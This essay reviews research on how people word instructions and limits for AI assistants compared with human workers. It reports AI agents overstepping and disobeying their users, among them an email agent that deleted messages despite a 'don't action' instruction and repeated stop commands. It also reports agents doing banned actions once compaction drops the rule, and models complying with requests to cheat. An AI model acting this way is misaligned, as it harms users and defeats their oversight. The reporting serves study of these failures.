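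A 2004 experiment used objects that have one name people strongly prefer, such as "bench", and another they accept but rarely choose, such as "seat". Participants named the object twice and saw on screen that their partner had understood. The partner then used the unpopular name. When participants named the object again, they switched to the unpopular name 67% of the time if they thought their partner was a computer, compared with 15% of the time if they thought it was a person.

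People gave up a word that had already worked and copied their partner's word instead. Politeness could explain some of this copying, but not why they copied a computer more than a person. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people were trying to make sure the computer understood.

In another experiment, from 2006, all participants expected to interact with a computer, and only the start-up screen differed. One screen announced a "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review that praised its low price. The other announced an "Advanced version: Professional edition", with a current date and a review that praised its sophisticated technology. People rated the advanced version as more competent but copied the basic version's words more. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports that, across five experiments that included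 typed and spoken conversations, people copied the words of computers more than those of humans, and the words of less capable computers more than those of capable ones.

The effect of the start-up screen persisted through a session in which the computer made no mistakes. People seem to revise their beliefs about other people more readily. In a similar experiment, participants copied a supposed non-native speaker more than a native speaker, but the difference disappeared when they could see that their partner understood them. If users treat assistants as those participants treated computers, a first impression could persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. However, these were short games, and months of daily use may be different.

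Choosing between "bench" and "seat" is very different from deciding whether to mention a lease. Experiments on how much people say are more relevant to that decision, but their results are less consistent. In a study described by Wu and Cai, adults telling the same story used more names and full descriptions, and fewer pronouns, with a second-language learner than with a native speaker. But when Dunn and Cai compared how people wrote to a supposed computer and a supposed human, people gave the computer more unnecessary detail in only one of three experiments, writing "the blue square" when there was just one square on the screen.

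In all three experiments, people matched their partner's level of detail. A 1991 experiment, which Branigan and colleagues also review, found something similar. People at first typed longer messages to a supposed person than to a supposed computer, but by the second half of the conversation, message length depended only on the partner's style. So an assistant that answers "Done." may receive shorter instructions than one that writes in paragraphs, whatever its user believes about it.

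The early messages in that experiment also show that people don't always say more when they expect little of the reader. A writer who doubts the reader's ability may add detail, or may cut the message down to something a simple machine could handle. Much of the risk of seeing an AI assistant as a tool comes from cutting the message down.

Today's assistants seem far more capable than a program with a 1987 copyright date. Wu and Cai argue that the older results came from beliefs about limited systems and should weaken for language models. Early evidence supports them. In one study of typed conversations, people moved towards a language model's wording at roughly the same rate as in conversations between humans. In a study of spoken conversations, people copied a partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial.

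Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o and found that users gradually moved towards the model's use of pronouns but showed no such change in topic-related words. This looks more like a social response than an attempt to help a limited machine. But the paper also cites a comparison of customer-service chats in which people's first messages to AI assistants were 14.5% less polite than those to human agents. For many users, fear of offending the assistant is therefore probably a minor reason to leave a constraint unsaid.

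If a fluent assistant resembles the advanced computer, users will put less work into making themselves understood. Their instructions may still be long, because wording a request clearly takes a different kind of effort from describing the task fully. The professionals in the study by Petridis and colleagues wrote about twice as much for an AI as for a human colleague.

Length is also a poor measure of how well users have protected themselves. Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*, studied 1,981 spoken instructions that 20 people gave to a remote robot, whose replies came from a hidden experimenter. Longer instructions led to more miscommunication, meaning that the robot asked for clarification or could not comply. This happened with 8% of instructions containing one request and 18% of those containing several.

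People who trusted the robot more also tended to use more words per instruction. The correlation was modest (0.33 across 40 measurements, two for each person), but it is evidence against the idea that trust simply makes people say less. Perhaps people who trust a robot give it bigger jobs at once. A long prompt can therefore be a sign of trust, and it may describe the goal in detail without stating any constraints.

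The robot could ask "How far left should I go?" because the instruction was plainly incomplete. "Clear out my old mail" is less obviously incomplete, so an assistant can carry it out without noticing that anything is missing.

### A robot's persona and the length of an explanation

*Eliciting information from people with a gendered humanoid robot* (Powers, Kramer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a robot's persona affects how much people tell it. A robot with a "male" or "female" persona asked people about the norms of romantic dating. The researchers expected people to assume that the female robot knew more about the subject, and so to explain less to it.

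People did use more words with the male robot, especially women discussing the norms for women. *Common Ground in Dialogue with a Gendered Humanoid Robot* (2005), which appears to describe the same study, adds that men generally did the opposite. This makes it less likely that everyone saw the female robot as the expert. People may have explained less to whichever robot seemed to share their experience. Either way, they adjusted what they said to what they thought the robot already knew.

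This study is closer to the mailbox problem than the picture-matching games are, because the persona changed how much information people gave. A user who hears that Alex is a personal secretary may assume that Alex knows which papers people keep, and leave that out. But in the study the robot asked questions, and nobody had to limit what it could do. People might explain little about office customs to a supposed secretary and still set a strict spending cap.

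Powers and colleagues suggest that designers could choose a persona to suit the amount of information they want. A robot should seem familiar with the subject if it needs quick answers, and unfamiliar if it needs full explanations. By the same logic, "Alex, who is new to your mailbox" might draw out more of the limits that users leave unsaid than "Alex, your personal secretary", though companies have a commercial reason to prefer the secretary.

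### Why gaps in human contracts do less harm

Economists and legal scholars have studied omissions like these in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the worker's interests match the employer's exactly. In practice nobody can write one. An order to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

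Some gaps exist because nobody can foresee everything, or because a court could not check whether the parties had kept to a term. Others exist because working out and drafting a term seems to take more effort than it is worth, which is the reasoning behind the mailbox rule. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and renegotiate. A mailbox owner who waits to see how the assistant does and corrects it afterwards takes this approach. It is sensible if the assistant archives messages, but much less so if it deletes them.

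Filling in only part of a contract can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the standard example of teachers who spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, because their pay depends on test scores. An assistant told to "get my inbox below 200 messages" might similarly delete a lease, since that counts towards the target as much as deleting an advertisement does. The comparison is loose because a prompt doesn't pay the assistant. Still, a user who sets a precise target probably needs limits more than one who asks for a general tidy-up.

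The central example in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. The mover's contract also has implied terms, which come from law and custom. A mover who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad name in the trade, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Employer and mover both know this, so the employer can safely leave vases out of the contract.

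Someone who treats an assistant as a person relies on the same supports, usually without thinking about them. The original argument was about reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train an AI system, not users' requests. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, but notes that the specific implications have been little explored. Some of the supports apply to a mailbox assistant much better than others.

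Knowledge of norms carries over best. The robot in the example had no information that vases matter, but a current language model has learned from an enormous amount of text what people tend to mind. If asked whether to throw away a signed lease, it would very probably advise against it.

But norms depend on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for treating trauma patients, unless perhaps the vase was sacred to those patients. They describe common sense as the ability to predict what a community will punish. For a mailbox, the community may be one family or an office of six people, and no training text describes their customs. A new secretary wouldn't know those customs either, but would learn them in the first few weeks. An assistant can do this only if it keeps a record of what it has learned.

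An agent can also know a norm and still not act on it. When the agent tested by Wang and colleagues lost its instruction to wait, the ordinary understanding that one doesn't delete someone else's mail without permission should have filled the gap as an implied term. The agent still had that understanding, but it sometimes deleted mail anyway.

Penalties that deter people transfer poorly to AI assistants. An assistant has no wages to lose and doesn't need a good reference. An angry user can cancel the subscription, which hurts the company and may improve a later version, but doesn't affect the assistant working on the mailbox today. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that outside penalties are hard to transfer to AI, and propose an artificial counterpart to guilt, in which a system would count an action as a loss whenever it predicted that a human community would judge it wrongful. Training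 a model to behave in ways that people approve of may partly serve this purpose, but users can't easily tell how well it has worked in their assistant.

Courts are also of limited help. They can settle a dispute between the user and the company, probably under terms the company wrote, but few people would go to court over a deleted message, and a judgment can't bring it back.

Renegotiation may be easier with an assistant than with a person. A human worker may want more money before agreeing to new terms, while an assistant can ask a question and follow the answer. This works only if someone is there to reply and the assistant recognises that its instructions don't cover the situation.

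Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a highly capable system's willingness to seek human input could show that it shares its user's aims. They warn that the number of questions alone would be a poor guide, because a system could ask when the answer hardly matters and go ahead without asking when it does. An assistant can mislead its user in this way even without such a strategy. If it checks with its user about ten shop offers, it will seem careful, and the user may then see no reason to mention the lease.

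## How instructions for an AI differ from instructions for a human

People who doubt that an AI has a human worker's common sense and conscience can be expected to write more down for it. Experienced users did so in the study closest to this question so far, by Petridis and colleagues. The evidence from ordinary chats is less clear, because people are more curt with an AI than with a human but don't seem to give it more information.

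### One project, two specifications

Petridis and colleagues recruited 16 of their coworkers at Google DeepMind: seven software engineers, six researchers and three people who design or build user interfaces. All had long experience with AI tools that work for some time on a single request. Each person chose a project that would take a few months, such as a gesture-driven musical instrument or a home renovation, and imagined handing it to a new member of their team. They spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI. Some wrote for the human first and others for the AI first, so that practice and tiredness would not favour either version.

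The researchers gave no advice on how to write. They said only that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models (then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) and could search the internet, write documents and run code. Afterwards they interviewed each person about the two versions.

Instructions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the human, but lengths varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 220 and 132 words. Some of the gap arose because at least two people copied everything from the human version into the AI version and then added to it.

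One engineer, who was planning a script-writing assistant, explained to the human why writers need such a tool but left that explanation out of his instructions to the AI. Although he told the AI "You are an expert engineer", he gave it less freedom to use that expertise, requiring a software framework that he had only suggested to the human.

The instructions for an AI contained three main additions. All 16 people specified what the AI should produce, often with templates or lists. One researcher wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel his research was, with reasons. Eight people named the sources that the AI should consult, and seven set conditions for checking in, such as requiring the AI to update a progress document every 24 hours.

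| Project | Written for the human | Written for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Script-writing assistant | Describes the tool and calls the document "inspiration only" | Prescribes character summaries, a five-act story arc, themes, titles and a sample conversation |
| Research for a home renovation | Explains the goal and the worries behind it | Repeats all of this and lists city departments, local history and social media posts to review |
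| Literature review on disability and technology | Invites the colleague to set up regular meetings | Requires approval before the search begins, and regular check-ins, for example every 5 to 10 articles |

Instructions can be twice as long without containing twice as many constraints. Prescribing the output mostly describes the goal in more detail. A list of sources can limit where the AI looks, but the renovation list invited the AI to add anything else that seemed useful, so it set a minimum. The check-in conditions are clearly constraints because they require the AI to ask first, but fewer than half of the participants wrote them. People also arranged meetings with human colleagues, but the colleagues did not have to stop work and wait for approval.

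Petridis and colleagues did not count prohibitions, budgets or stopping conditions, so it is unclear whether the versions written for an AI contained more of them. One designer wrote "Never make assumptions", but that restricts how the AI reasons more than what it may do. The projects mostly called for research, designs and prototypes, so people had less to protect than someone giving an AI access to a mailbox, and little reason to think about spending or deletion.

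### Four beliefs behind the extra words

In the interviews, Petridis and colleagues found four beliefs about how an AI differs from a colleague, concerning its judgement, drive, knowledge and capacity.

Participants expected the AI to follow the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated system that needed a lot of maintenance, creating a "huge dev-ops nightmare". He thought a human colleague would realise the project needed something simpler. Another engineer feared the AI would take "the easiest possible route" and declare the job finished too early. To prevent this, people broke their goals into steps and added criteria for success, whereas they trusted colleagues to "read between the lines".

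They also expected the AI to keep going when it should stop. The designer who banned assumptions thought it would "just steamroll right ahead", and an engineer thought that an AI facing an ambiguous choice would pick one direction and "go all in on it". They added the check-in conditions for this reason. One researcher added several checkpoints because her list of instructions seemed intimidatingly final. Some people also wanted to slow the AI down so they could keep up. With a human, they were more concerned about motivation, so they explained why the project mattered and asked whether the colleague would be interested in parts of it.

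The AI seemed to know a great deal, but people did not trust it to apply the right knowledge. The researcher reviewing work on disability chose the background material herself to control the AI's starting point. With humans, people relied on hiring to select someone who would know what to apply. The designer planning a renovation said that if a human expert did not know to consult the planning department, "I shouldn't hire them in the first place".

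Finally, participants thought of human attention as scarce and the AI's as almost unlimited. One would have given the AI "every file I've ever written", while another said she would not give a person 5,000 files at once. A third planned to have pairs of AI agents compete with one another because "their time is free". Petridis and colleagues note that employees of a large technology company rarely have to think about the cost of computing. A user who pays for each request might share fewer files or run fewer agents.

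People's beliefs about an AI's capacity could lead them to write longer instructions even if they trusted it as much as a colleague. A long document takes up a colleague's time and may offend them, whereas one participant thought that an AI would not feel "overwhelmed or insulted". Each extra clause therefore has less of a downside, so more clauses are worth writing under the decision rule for the mailbox. The study cannot show how much of the extra length came from this belief and how much from doubts about the AI's judgement.

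Together, the other beliefs are closer to the agent view than to the tool view. A tool might follow instructions literally, but it would not push ahead on its own. Here, the agent view was accompanied by requests for the assistant to stop and ask.

### Permission to explore

Some participants had written so many orders that they worried the AI would do nothing beyond them, so they explicitly gave it permission to explore. One designer demanded daily reports, then told the AI to explore as widely as it saw fit. Petridis and colleagues report that the instructions for humans included no such permission because people took a colleague's creative freedom for granted.

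The examples themselves suggest a less sharp difference between instructions for humans and for AI. The human version of the script-writing project included a note about a diagram that the person would be "free to deviate from", and another human version left room for "pivoting". People mentioned freedom to colleagues as part of the general character of the project, whereas for the AI it was more often an exception to a list of rules.

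Permission for an AI to use its judgement may need its own limits. A mailbox owner might write ten rules about which newsletters to remove, then add "use your judgement with the rest". That clause covers every email the rules don't mention, including the one with the owner's lease.

### Limits of the comparison

The writer could also assume more common ground with the imagined colleague, who had been through a hiring process and worked for the same organisation. Petridis and colleagues see a parallel with crowdsourcing, in which people post jobs online for workers they may never meet. Instructions that are too sparse leave those workers guessing, and ones that are too dense overwhelm them. A human stranger might therefore receive much the same detailed orders as the AI did. If so, missing common ground would explain the difference in instructions better than the AI's nature would.

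Each participant also wrote both versions within an hour. They could probably tell that the researchers were interested in the difference, and may have exaggerated it.

No human or AI carried out the projects, so it is unclear whether the longer specifications would have worked better, or what people would have added after the first mistake. The researchers expect detailed plans to work poorly when a project changes halfway through.

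The participants also shared one employer, and many wrote specifications as part of their jobs. Petridis and colleagues suggest that people without technical training might respond to the same doubts by giving informal instructions or by not delegating at all. The study did not control for participants' past successes and failures with AI. Newer models have since replaced the ones they had in mind, so the same people might write differently now.

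### What customers write to people and chatbots

In *Mind the Gap*, Amazon researchers Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' opening messages to human customer-service agents with those to chatbots built on language models. The customers had written the messages for their own purposes. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Messages to humans, compared with messages to chatbots |
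|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher |
| Grammar | 5.3% higher |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher |
| Informativeness | 0.5% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Explicitness and clarity | 0.5% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Emotional intensity | 0.9% lower (not statistically significant) |

Only the relative differences are public. If messages to chatbots had an average politeness score of 3, for example, messages to humans would average about 3.4. Customers were noticeably more polite to humans, but they seem to have explained their problems about equally well to both.

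An example from the same work shows how this is possible. In the original message, the user greets the assistant, mentions a trip to Paris next month and asks for help finding good flights and hotels. A model's deliberately terse version, "paris next month. flights hotels?", drops the courtesy but keeps the destination, the date and both requests.

These scores do not measure constraints. "Cancel my order" is clear and gives an agent something to act on, but it leaves out what to do if half of the order has already shipped. Two messages could get the same score for explicitness even if only one contained a limit.

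Customers also did not end up with a human or a chatbot at random, so the two groups may have had different problems. Zhang and Yu describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but they report no measure of length. In an earlier study they cite, customers wrote more words per message when a chat service disclosed that humans were involved, mainly because they wanted to make a good impression. People can therefore also write more when they expect a human reader, but the words they add to be polite don't specify the task any further.

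Tone may still affect how well software understands a request. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to identify what customers wanted. Its accuracy on messages to chatbots was 2.9% higher when it was trained on a mixture of styles than when it was trained only on messages to humans. Rewriting the blunt messages to sound more like messages to humans before the model read them lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed small clues. An assistant that tidies a user's wording before acting on it could lose a constraint in the same way.

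### The same tutor under two labels

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) kept the recipient the same and changed what people believed about it. Each of 27 introductory computer science students had two typed tutoring sessions, in which they explained what short pieces of Python code did. The students believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same researcher played both. The team said that it had slowed the AI's replies to give students time to think.

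The tutor first used accounts named "AI Tutor" and "Human Tutor". After ten students, the tutor worried that knowing which role they were playing might affect their teaching. Both sessions then used an account called "Tutor", so the tutor no longer knew what each student believed.

In interviews, 14 students said they had behaved the same way with both tutors. Others described one or more differences. Nine had been more sociable with the supposed human, and eight had made direct, specific requests of the supposed AI. Seven had expected the human to infer more of what they meant, so they spelled out more for the AI.

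One student tried to be explicit by giving the AI "more details so I get a better answer out of it", while another kept questions short to make them clear. Unlike the seven, three students were more careful with the human than with the AI. One of them organised their thoughts before writing to the human but expected the AI to "organize my thoughts for me". As assistants get better at interpreting rough requests, more people may come to expect this and leave more unsaid.

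The students also shared some of the professionals' beliefs about capacity. One did not want to overwhelm the human with questions but felt comfortable sending the AI several messages at once.

All of this comes from what students said about themselves after an interviewer asked whether they behaved differently. Vu and colleagues had the chat logs but did not score how explicit the students' messages were. They also did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the human tutor sounded like an AI, which may have reduced the differences. A request for help with Python also gives the tutor no power to delete or buy anything, so the students had few limits to set.

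### Blunt requests with missing constraints

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data through a tool in which a language model classifies each conversation and researchers see only grouped results. The model classified 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning they gave terse commands or bare requests without softening them or acknowledging the AI's work. It classified 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite and fewer than 1% as rude.

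The study has no human recipients for comparison, so its figures can't establish that people are blunt because the recipient is an AI. Colleagues who exchange messages all day also skip greetings.

It reports an average specificity score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 means "key constraints still missing" and 4 means that the user mentions them. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the whole result at once, whereas the professionals wrote step-by-step instructions.

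People were more specific when more was at stake. The average score was 21% higher for high-stakes tasks, such as legal filings, than for private tasks with no lasting consequences. If the low-stakes conversations scored no higher than the overall average, the high-stakes ones averaged at most about 3.3, so even then the typical user would have left out important constraints.

About half of the conversations contained some difficulty or misunderstanding. In 61% of those, the model classified the problem as at least partly due to something the user had not specified, usually followed by a misinterpretation by the AI.

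The exact scores may be inaccurate. Shao and colleagues refined each classification until it agreed with their own judgement on only ten sample conversations from another data set, and they could not read the Claude.ai conversations themselves. The data also exclude products in which Claude acts as an agent, so they show how people write when the AI mainly replies with text.

### Why documents and chats give different results

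These studies differ most clearly in whether people gave instructions in a planned document or in a conversation. The professionals tried to anticipate months of work, and one compared this to sending instructions to a Mars rover, where it takes a long time to discover a mistake. Chat users can leave something out and add it after seeing the reply. Shao and colleagues found that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the least important tasks.

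*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that short instructions can work. In its experiments, people told GPT-5 how to change a computer-drawn animal to look more like a reference picture. They wrote about 18 words per round, or roughly 270 words over 15 rounds, which is not far below the average number of words the professionals wrote for an AI.

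The drawings generally improved from round to round. When GPT-5 gave the instructions instead, it wrote about 755 words each time and the drawings got worse. Limiting it to 10, 20 or 30 words did not solve the problem, so neither long nor short instructions are better in themselves.

People in this experiment could see the result of every instruction. Before continuing, they also chose between the latest drawing and the previous one, so they could discard a bad change. When Hu and colleagues removed that choice, the final drawings were significantly worse. Brief instructions were therefore safest when people could see and undo mistakes.

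A mailbox assistant may look like a chat but behave more like a months-long project. Someone who types "clear out my old mail" may expect to correct the assistant after its first few choices, but it could process hundreds of messages before replying. Relying on later corrections, which works when asking for a drawing, would then fail to protect a lease among those messages.

The human recipients also differed. A customer-service agent is usually a stranger who follows company procedures, so a customer has little more in common with the agent than with the chatbot and little reason to explain the problem differently to each. The imagined colleague was already on the writer's team. This difference could explain why the professionals spelled out more for the AI while the customers did not.

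Expertise probably contributes too. Someone who has watched a coding agent spend an hour on the wrong approach knows why a check-in is useful. A first-year student has had fewer chances to learn this, and a customer may just want a refund. The professionals were also used to writing plans, so they could turn their doubts into detailed instructions more easily than most people.

Finally, the tutoring study relied on what students remembered, whereas Zhang and Yu measured what customers wrote. Students may have felt they were being more explicit without writing anything that a reader would notice. Seven students explained more to the AI and three took more care with the human, and opposite changes like these can cancel out in an average. The label could therefore matter a great deal to some users even if the average difference is near zero.

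### Experiments that vary the persona

No study yet appears to have randomly assigned personas to one assistant and scored the constraints that users write, but several recent papers include parts of such an experiment.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment with a relational persona on a language-model platform. The persona's effects depended on what users had come to do and persisted as they continued to use the service. This is evidence that a persona can change behaviour outside a laboratory, but the study concerns how much and how people used the service, not the limits they set for the AI. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) analysed data from 170 people and found that agents with a persona produced more rapport than agents without one. In one condition, people chose their agent's persona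 from five candidates, so some of the benefit may have come from choosing.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026) manipulated users' mental models directly. One group watched a video meant to give them a functional understanding of a writing assistant, and the other watched one meant to give them a structural understanding. Both groups then had 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant. The videos changed how people understood the system, but neither presented it as a different character, and participants weren't asked to set rules for an agent.

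*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scores constraints, using about 33,000 separate observations, but it gives the persona to the model and evaluates the model's responses. It found a decline with personas that response length did not explain. An experiment on users would need to keep this effect on the model out of its results, for example by collecting everyone's instructions before the assistant replies.

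The writing task used by Petridis and colleagues would suit such an experiment. Each participant would write for one AI, described either as software or as a named colleague, without knowing about the other description. The researchers would then count the constraints of each kind.

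## What people omit when they treat the assistant as a person

A user who treats an assistant as a person leaves out constraints that a person would follow without being told. People learn from a correction, remember what they have agreed to and hesitate to do wrong, and they are usually about as good at one task as at a similar one. An assistant may lack any of these traits, and each one the user assumes it has makes a different constraint seem unnecessary.

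| Assumed trait | What the user leaves out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from a correction | How far the correction reaches and how long it lasts | The assistant restores one letter from the landlord and deletes the next |
| Remembers instructions | A safeguard that works even if the instruction is lost | Late in a long session, it deletes mail without asking |
| Has a conscience | A ban on a specific dishonest act | It invents a fault to get a refund |
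| Is evenly competent | A limit to the kinds of work it has already done well | It sorts newsletters correctly, then throws out a legal notice |

Researchers have separately studied how novices write prompts, what agents do once a limit is gone, and what people conclude from one good answer. None of them measured whether people leave out constraints because they see the assistant as a person, so that link is an inference.

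### Corrections that apply only once

When a secretary throws out a letter from the landlord, their employer only needs to say "not that one". The secretary will work out that letters from the letting agent should be kept too, and will still remember this next month. Someone who says only "not that one" to an AI assistant hasn't told it what else the rule covers or how long it applies.

In *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise bring habits like this to a chatbot. Participants used BotDesigner, a tool for improving a chatbot through prompts alone, and tried ideas as they came up instead of testing them systematically. The researchers identified expectations from instructing other people and a tendency to overgeneralise as barriers to writing good prompts.

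Participants rarely repeated an instruction. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that they avoided repetition even after hearing that it could help, and tended to be polite to the model. Chuniversiteit's summary of the paper adds that they kept to socially acceptable phrasing even when visibly frustrated.

They also preferred telling the chatbot what to do over showing it examples, despite evidence that examples worked. Some worried that an example would not generalise to other cases. So they trusted the chatbot to apply a general instruction as a person would, but not to learn from an example that way. Two participants seemed to think it would remember earlier conversations, and non-programmers in particular found it strange that a chatbot starts afresh each time.

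Some of these habits do much less harm with newer models. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent obeyed its instruction to wait without repetition or examples, at least before compaction. Users have changed too, and most of those in the Claude.ai study by Shao and colleagues were blunt. Some assistants can now save a correction and read it in later sessions, so the two participants who expected the chatbot to remember would be right about some current products.

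A saved correction can still be too narrow. If the assistant notes only that the user wanted one letter back, the correction doesn't cover other letters. "From now on, keep everything from my landlord or the letting agent" makes clear what to keep and for how long. The user can also ask to see what the assistant saved.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) quotes this instruction and describes the screenshots she posted.

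The agent started deleting messages. The screenshots show commands meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, and to continue until nothing old was left. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but the commands kept coming. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

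Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who said at a conference that it deleted the entire inbox. The list of messages to keep makes the smaller figure more plausible.

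According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. That would fit the agent's behavior, since it kept working on the task but stopped waiting for approval. But this is her own diagnosis, and she was not certain of it. When someone suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

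Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. It may not have read them until it finished a series of commands, but neither Yue's posts nor the news reports establish this.

Yue had written the constraint that most users would forget, but she lacked a limit that would hold if the instruction disappeared, such as a permission that did not allow deletion. Yan (2026) uses the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

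Afterwards the agent apologised, said it had saved her rule to memory as a hard rule, and promised "It won't happen again." An apology like this from a secretary would be some evidence of better behaviour, but the only useful part of the agent's response is the saved rule, which is just another instruction.

### How often limits disappear

Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens more widely. They inserted one constraint into each of a set of long conversations, had a model compact each conversation, and checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained.

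In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of constraints survived when the session was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the share fell as sessions grew towards 100,000 tokens. A small test inbox is therefore misleading, because it is less likely to trigger compaction, and if it does, the constraint is more likely to survive.

The team also varied the wording, beginning some constraints with "This is an important constraint:", some with "For the rest of this session", and some with both. The results here are for agent sessions that gpt-oss-120b summarised under two prompts. The researchers chose the Pi prompt to match the one in Yue's incident.

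| Wording of the constraint | Survived, Anthropic prompt | Survived, Pi prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 9.1% | 24.4% |
| Marked as important | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| Says that it lasts for the session | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| Both phrases | 24.1% | 37.1% |

Either phrase helped, but more than 60% of constraints were lost even with the best wording. Repeating a constraint in several messages also made it more likely to be kept, with little further gain after about 30 messages. The novices' reluctance to repeat themselves would therefore still put them at a disadvantage, but now because a summary might leave the instruction out.

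Larger models have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports tests of several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between developers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

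The researchers' explanation for this difference is that the agent can re-read its unfinished work from files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. For the two models with the longest context windows, compacting earlier or later made little difference to how well they did the task. A user who judges an assistant by its finished work may therefore not notice that it has lost a rule.

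*Governance Decay* (2026) describes the same pattern across seven model families and four compaction methods: an agent refuses a banned action while it can read the policy, then performs it after the summary omits the policy.

In the most effective remedy that Wang and colleagues tested, a small second model reads each message from the user, copies any constraint into a separate list, and adds the list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of constraints. The remedy does not depend on the user's wording, but few users will know whether their assistant has anything like it.

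### Requests that a person might refuse

Someone who asks an accountant to reduce a tax bill rarely adds "without lying", because the accountant has a conscience and could lose their licence. Köbis and his coauthors tested what happens when a language model takes the accountant's place.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent that would report die rolls for them. Each roll paid one cent per spot reported, so overstating a roll earned more. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a bonus for following the instructions.

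Participants reported requesting some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, with no reliable difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a second experiment, people earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more dishonesty from the machine, intending it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human agent.

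The agents' behavior differed far more than their instructions did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that both humans and GPT-4 followed honest instructions over 96% of the time. When told to cheat fully, humans complied 42% of the time in the die-roll experiment and GPT-4 93%. In the tax experiment, the rates were 26% and 61%.

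The wording of the instructions does not explain this gap, which remained when Köbis and colleagues swapped the die-roll instructions written for humans and machines without telling the agents. The gap also appeared with models other than GPT-4. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

The high compliance with honest instructions is reassuring for an honest user. The danger is greater for someone who relies on the agent to refuse another person's instructions. A manager who replaces a clerk with an assistant may not realise that the clerk used to refuse some improper requests from the sales team. The manager never had to write a rule against those requests for the clerk, but has to write one for the assistant.

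The researchers tested three messages for preventing cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second said that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest. The third was an outright ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instructions.

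The ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best in both experiments. It cut the odds of compliance to about 0.8% of their previous level in the die-roll experiment and 6% in the tax experiment. As a rough illustration, that would reduce a compliance rate of 95% to about 13% in the first experiment and a rate of 60% to about 8% in the second. So "do not claim that the parcel arrived damaged" should do more to keep a refund request honest than "be ethical", but it covers only the lie the user thought of.

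These models are now old, and current ones may comply at very different rates. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to stop from complying, so newer models don't necessarily behave more ethically.

### Leaving honesty out on purpose

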